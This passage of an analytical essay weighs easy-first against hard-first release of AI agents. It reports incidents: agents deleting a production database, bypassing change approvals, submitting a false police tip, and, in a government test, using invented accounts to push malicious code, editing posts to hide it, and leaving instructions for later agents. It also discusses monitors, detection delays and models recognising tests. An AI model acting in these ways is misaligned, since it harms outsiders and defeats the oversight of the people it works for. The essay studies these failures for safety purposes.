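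The shop's history supports looking for frequent failures where each one does little harm. It also supports starting with easier customers, since Anthropic spent months with its own employees before inviting the journalists. But there is no evidence of what would have happened if the journalists had come first. They might have exposed the same weaknesses sooner, or caused so many failures that nobody could tell which repairs were working.

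### Routine work with access to live systems

The shop could lose only its own small budget. Coding agents with access to live systems have done much more damage, often during routine work like the job that led to the deletion of PocketOS's database. Wang and colleagues describe two other cases from 2025. In July, an agent from Replit deleted a company founder's production database during a freeze on changes, and the founder found out only afterward.

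In the other case, Amazon assigned its agent Kiro to fix a bug. The agent inherited an engineer's extra access rights and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to the live system. It took one of Amazon's cloud services offline in mainland China for about 13 hours, cutting off customers who had never used the agent.

Both organisations had a limit that should have prevented the damage, but the agents had enough access to ignore it. A faster response would have prevented little of the harm at Replit, because a single action caused all of it. An agent's access therefore needs to be narrow before it starts, even if the work is easy and the agent has a good record.

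A supervised trial may show what kinds of mistakes to expect but not how much damage they could do. Wang and colleagues found the same 12 kinds of failure in incidents where people took part in each step and in those where the agent worked mostly alone. When agents had more autonomy, the failures took different forms, and some were irreversible or harmed people who had never used the agent. The incidents came from many products, so they can't show how any one agent's behavior would change with less supervision.

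### Tests that reached real people

A test with live internet access can affect outsiders, which makes it a deployment even if nobody planned one. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder, had a form for sending information to the Philadelphia police, and the model used it to submit a false tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

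Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not forbidden submitting forms. Filling in a form is easy, and on most pages a false entry would do little harm. But a random sample of web pages will include a few where a false entry would do serious harm, just as a random sample of refunds includes some large ones. If one page in 10,000 had a form this sensitive, a test on 100,000 pages would include about ten of them.

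The tip did little damage because the police website marked it as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October. The spam filter prevented a wasted investigation, but it also made it less likely that anyone outside Anthropic would notice the mistake.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip and several other cases. Claude had also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that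 its monitoring would catch such actions.

According to Anthropic, most of these actions had a common cause: when Claude couldn't complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This makes difficulty harder to separate from stakes. A harder task may make an agent fail more often, but it may also lead the agent to look for a way out of the setting its developers chose, into places where they haven't limited the harm.

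A more serious case occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI was measuring how well seven models could solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It gave them open internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters to see the most they could do. UK AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

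In the worst run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

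Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. The remaining case was one of 35 runs with an OpenAI model, or about 3%. These percentages are less reliable than they look because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so a failure in one run could make a failure in another more likely.

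The exercise was difficult, and AISI had made some runs harder by mistake. A faulty instruction led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the problem without leaving the permitted network. AISI thinks models are more likely to break rules when a task is nearly impossible. But the agent also broke rules in some runs where it had everything it needed, so difficulty doesn't fully explain its conduct.

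Hard-first supporters see the incident as evidence that a hard setting can reveal a dangerous failure that routine work might have hidden for much longer. AISI had never before seen an AI agent try to deceive real people in this way without being prompted to. But the institute meant to run the exercise on a simulated network, and the outcome depended partly on an alert maintainer. AISI could have confined the agents to a simulated internet and still learned that they would attack, without exposing anyone to harm.

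AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun checking that each task can be solved in the intended way. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. These measures keep the tasks hard but limit the harm an agent could do.

### How long the failures went unnoticed

The harm formula separates the harm done before anyone notices a failure from the harm done while people respond. In these incidents, noticing the failure usually took much longer than stopping the agent.

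| Incident | When the agent acted | When someone noticed | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsroom shop | November to December 2025 | At once | The customers had caused the failures |
| Intrusion into an outside system during an Anthropic test | January 2026 | August 2026 | Staff were collecting test records for outside reviewers |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | Anthropic found it in its test logs |
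| AISI's hacking exercise | 25 to 28 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | An alert about unusual network traffic |

AISI staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. But the agents' activity had begun up to three days earlier, so a faster response would have prevented little of it. The alert came from the institute's general security monitoring, because nobody was watching the exercise as it ran.

The model's false tip went unnoticed for 72 days. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date Anthropic found it, and the company told the police nine days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". If the model had been submitting false tips regularly, it could have sent many more in those weeks.

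Developers can miss an AI agent's failures even when they search for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained access to real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The company that built the exercises had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records. It missed the fourth, the January intrusion, because the search left out some tests that also had internet access.

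Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious. The larger search is more reassuring than the first, but it depended on an AI model's judgement and could find only actions that left a trace in the records.

With so few cases, a detection rate of three out of four has a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 99%. A developer who estimates the detection probability in the harm formula from a handful of incidents is therefore mostly guessing. Planting known failures among the records, as Srivastava suggests for employees' work, would give a better estimate.

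In these cases, people noticed dramatic failures in hard settings sooner than a quiet one during an ordinary task. This fits the earlier assumption that employees watch difficult work more closely, which would favour hard-first release, but difficulty was probably not the main reason. The journalists were trying to cause failures, and AISI's agent happened to use a network that security software is set to detect. The January intrusion also happened during a hacking exercise, yet it took about seven months to find. These delays cover only failures that somebody eventually found, so the typical delay across all failures could be longer.

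The best protection against an action that takes seconds and can't be undone is a check before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program introduced in August 2026 that monitors tests as they run. If a model tries to break out or unexpectedly gains internet access, the program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But it might not have stopped the false tip, because the model was supposed to have internet access and only filled in a form.

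### Agents that suspect a test

A developer who relies on results from an early setting has to assume that the agent will behave the same way later. This assumption is less safe now that several models often recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators studied the model's internal workings during test conversations, and in 43% of these they found signs that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

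We can't tell from those percentages whether suspecting a test made the models behave better or worse. If Mythos 5.2 misbehaved in 1% of all the conversations but never in the 43% where it suspected a test, it would have misbehaved in about 1.75% of the rest. If real use resembled the rest, the test would understate the danger. But an agent may also behave worse when it suspects a test, because it thinks no real person can get hurt. The test would then overstate the danger. As cheema points out, Anthropic has provided little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

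The AISI incident raised the same problem, because Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) replayed the exercise in a simulated copy to test whether this explained the attacks. It found that the model's reasons for thinking so were invalid, and that the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

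UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reported that telling the model its target was real did not lower the rate of attacks. Anthropic got a similar result when it edited a record from one of its own four incidents to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but still attacked. The belief that nobody real was involved may therefore have been more of an excuse than a cause. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad conduct in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to think the test isn't real.

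Good conduct is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed exercise, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If training explains it, the newer models should also behave better in real use, but an improvement due to awareness could disappear in a setting that they take to be real.

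This uncertainty weakens the evidence from any early setting, whether easy or hard, that an agent can recognise as a trial. An agent doing real work at low stakes has less reason to suspect a test, because the customers and payments are real, but it could still behave differently when more is at stake. A pilot also gives developers more time to observe the agent than a test does. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes Anthropic's 24-hour review of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, before the company used it more widely as an internal agent. The review was too short to reproduce long tasks on connected systems, so the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use.

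### What a direct comparison would need

None of these organisations started some copies of an agent in an easy setting and others in a hard one to compare the results. Anthropic could do this by opening 20 of its shops, each with a budget of $500, and randomly assigning ten to friendly customers and ten to customers who had agreed to try to cheat. Even if every shop lost its whole budget, the total loss would be $10,000.

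Each group would need its own repair team with the same number of hours, and the teams could not share what they learned. After two months, all 20 shops would face the same new mix of customers. The researchers would count each shop's failures after that change and its losses since the start of the experiment. They would also have to record how much time each team spent diagnosing failures, since one of the main objections to a hard start is that failures arrive faster than people can understand them.

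A trial with twenty shops could detect only a large difference between the two orders, and the result might not apply to an agent that handles medical records or live databases. But it would use the same model from the same company, with shops randomly assigned to the harder or easier start, unlike the comparison between Waymo and Cruise.
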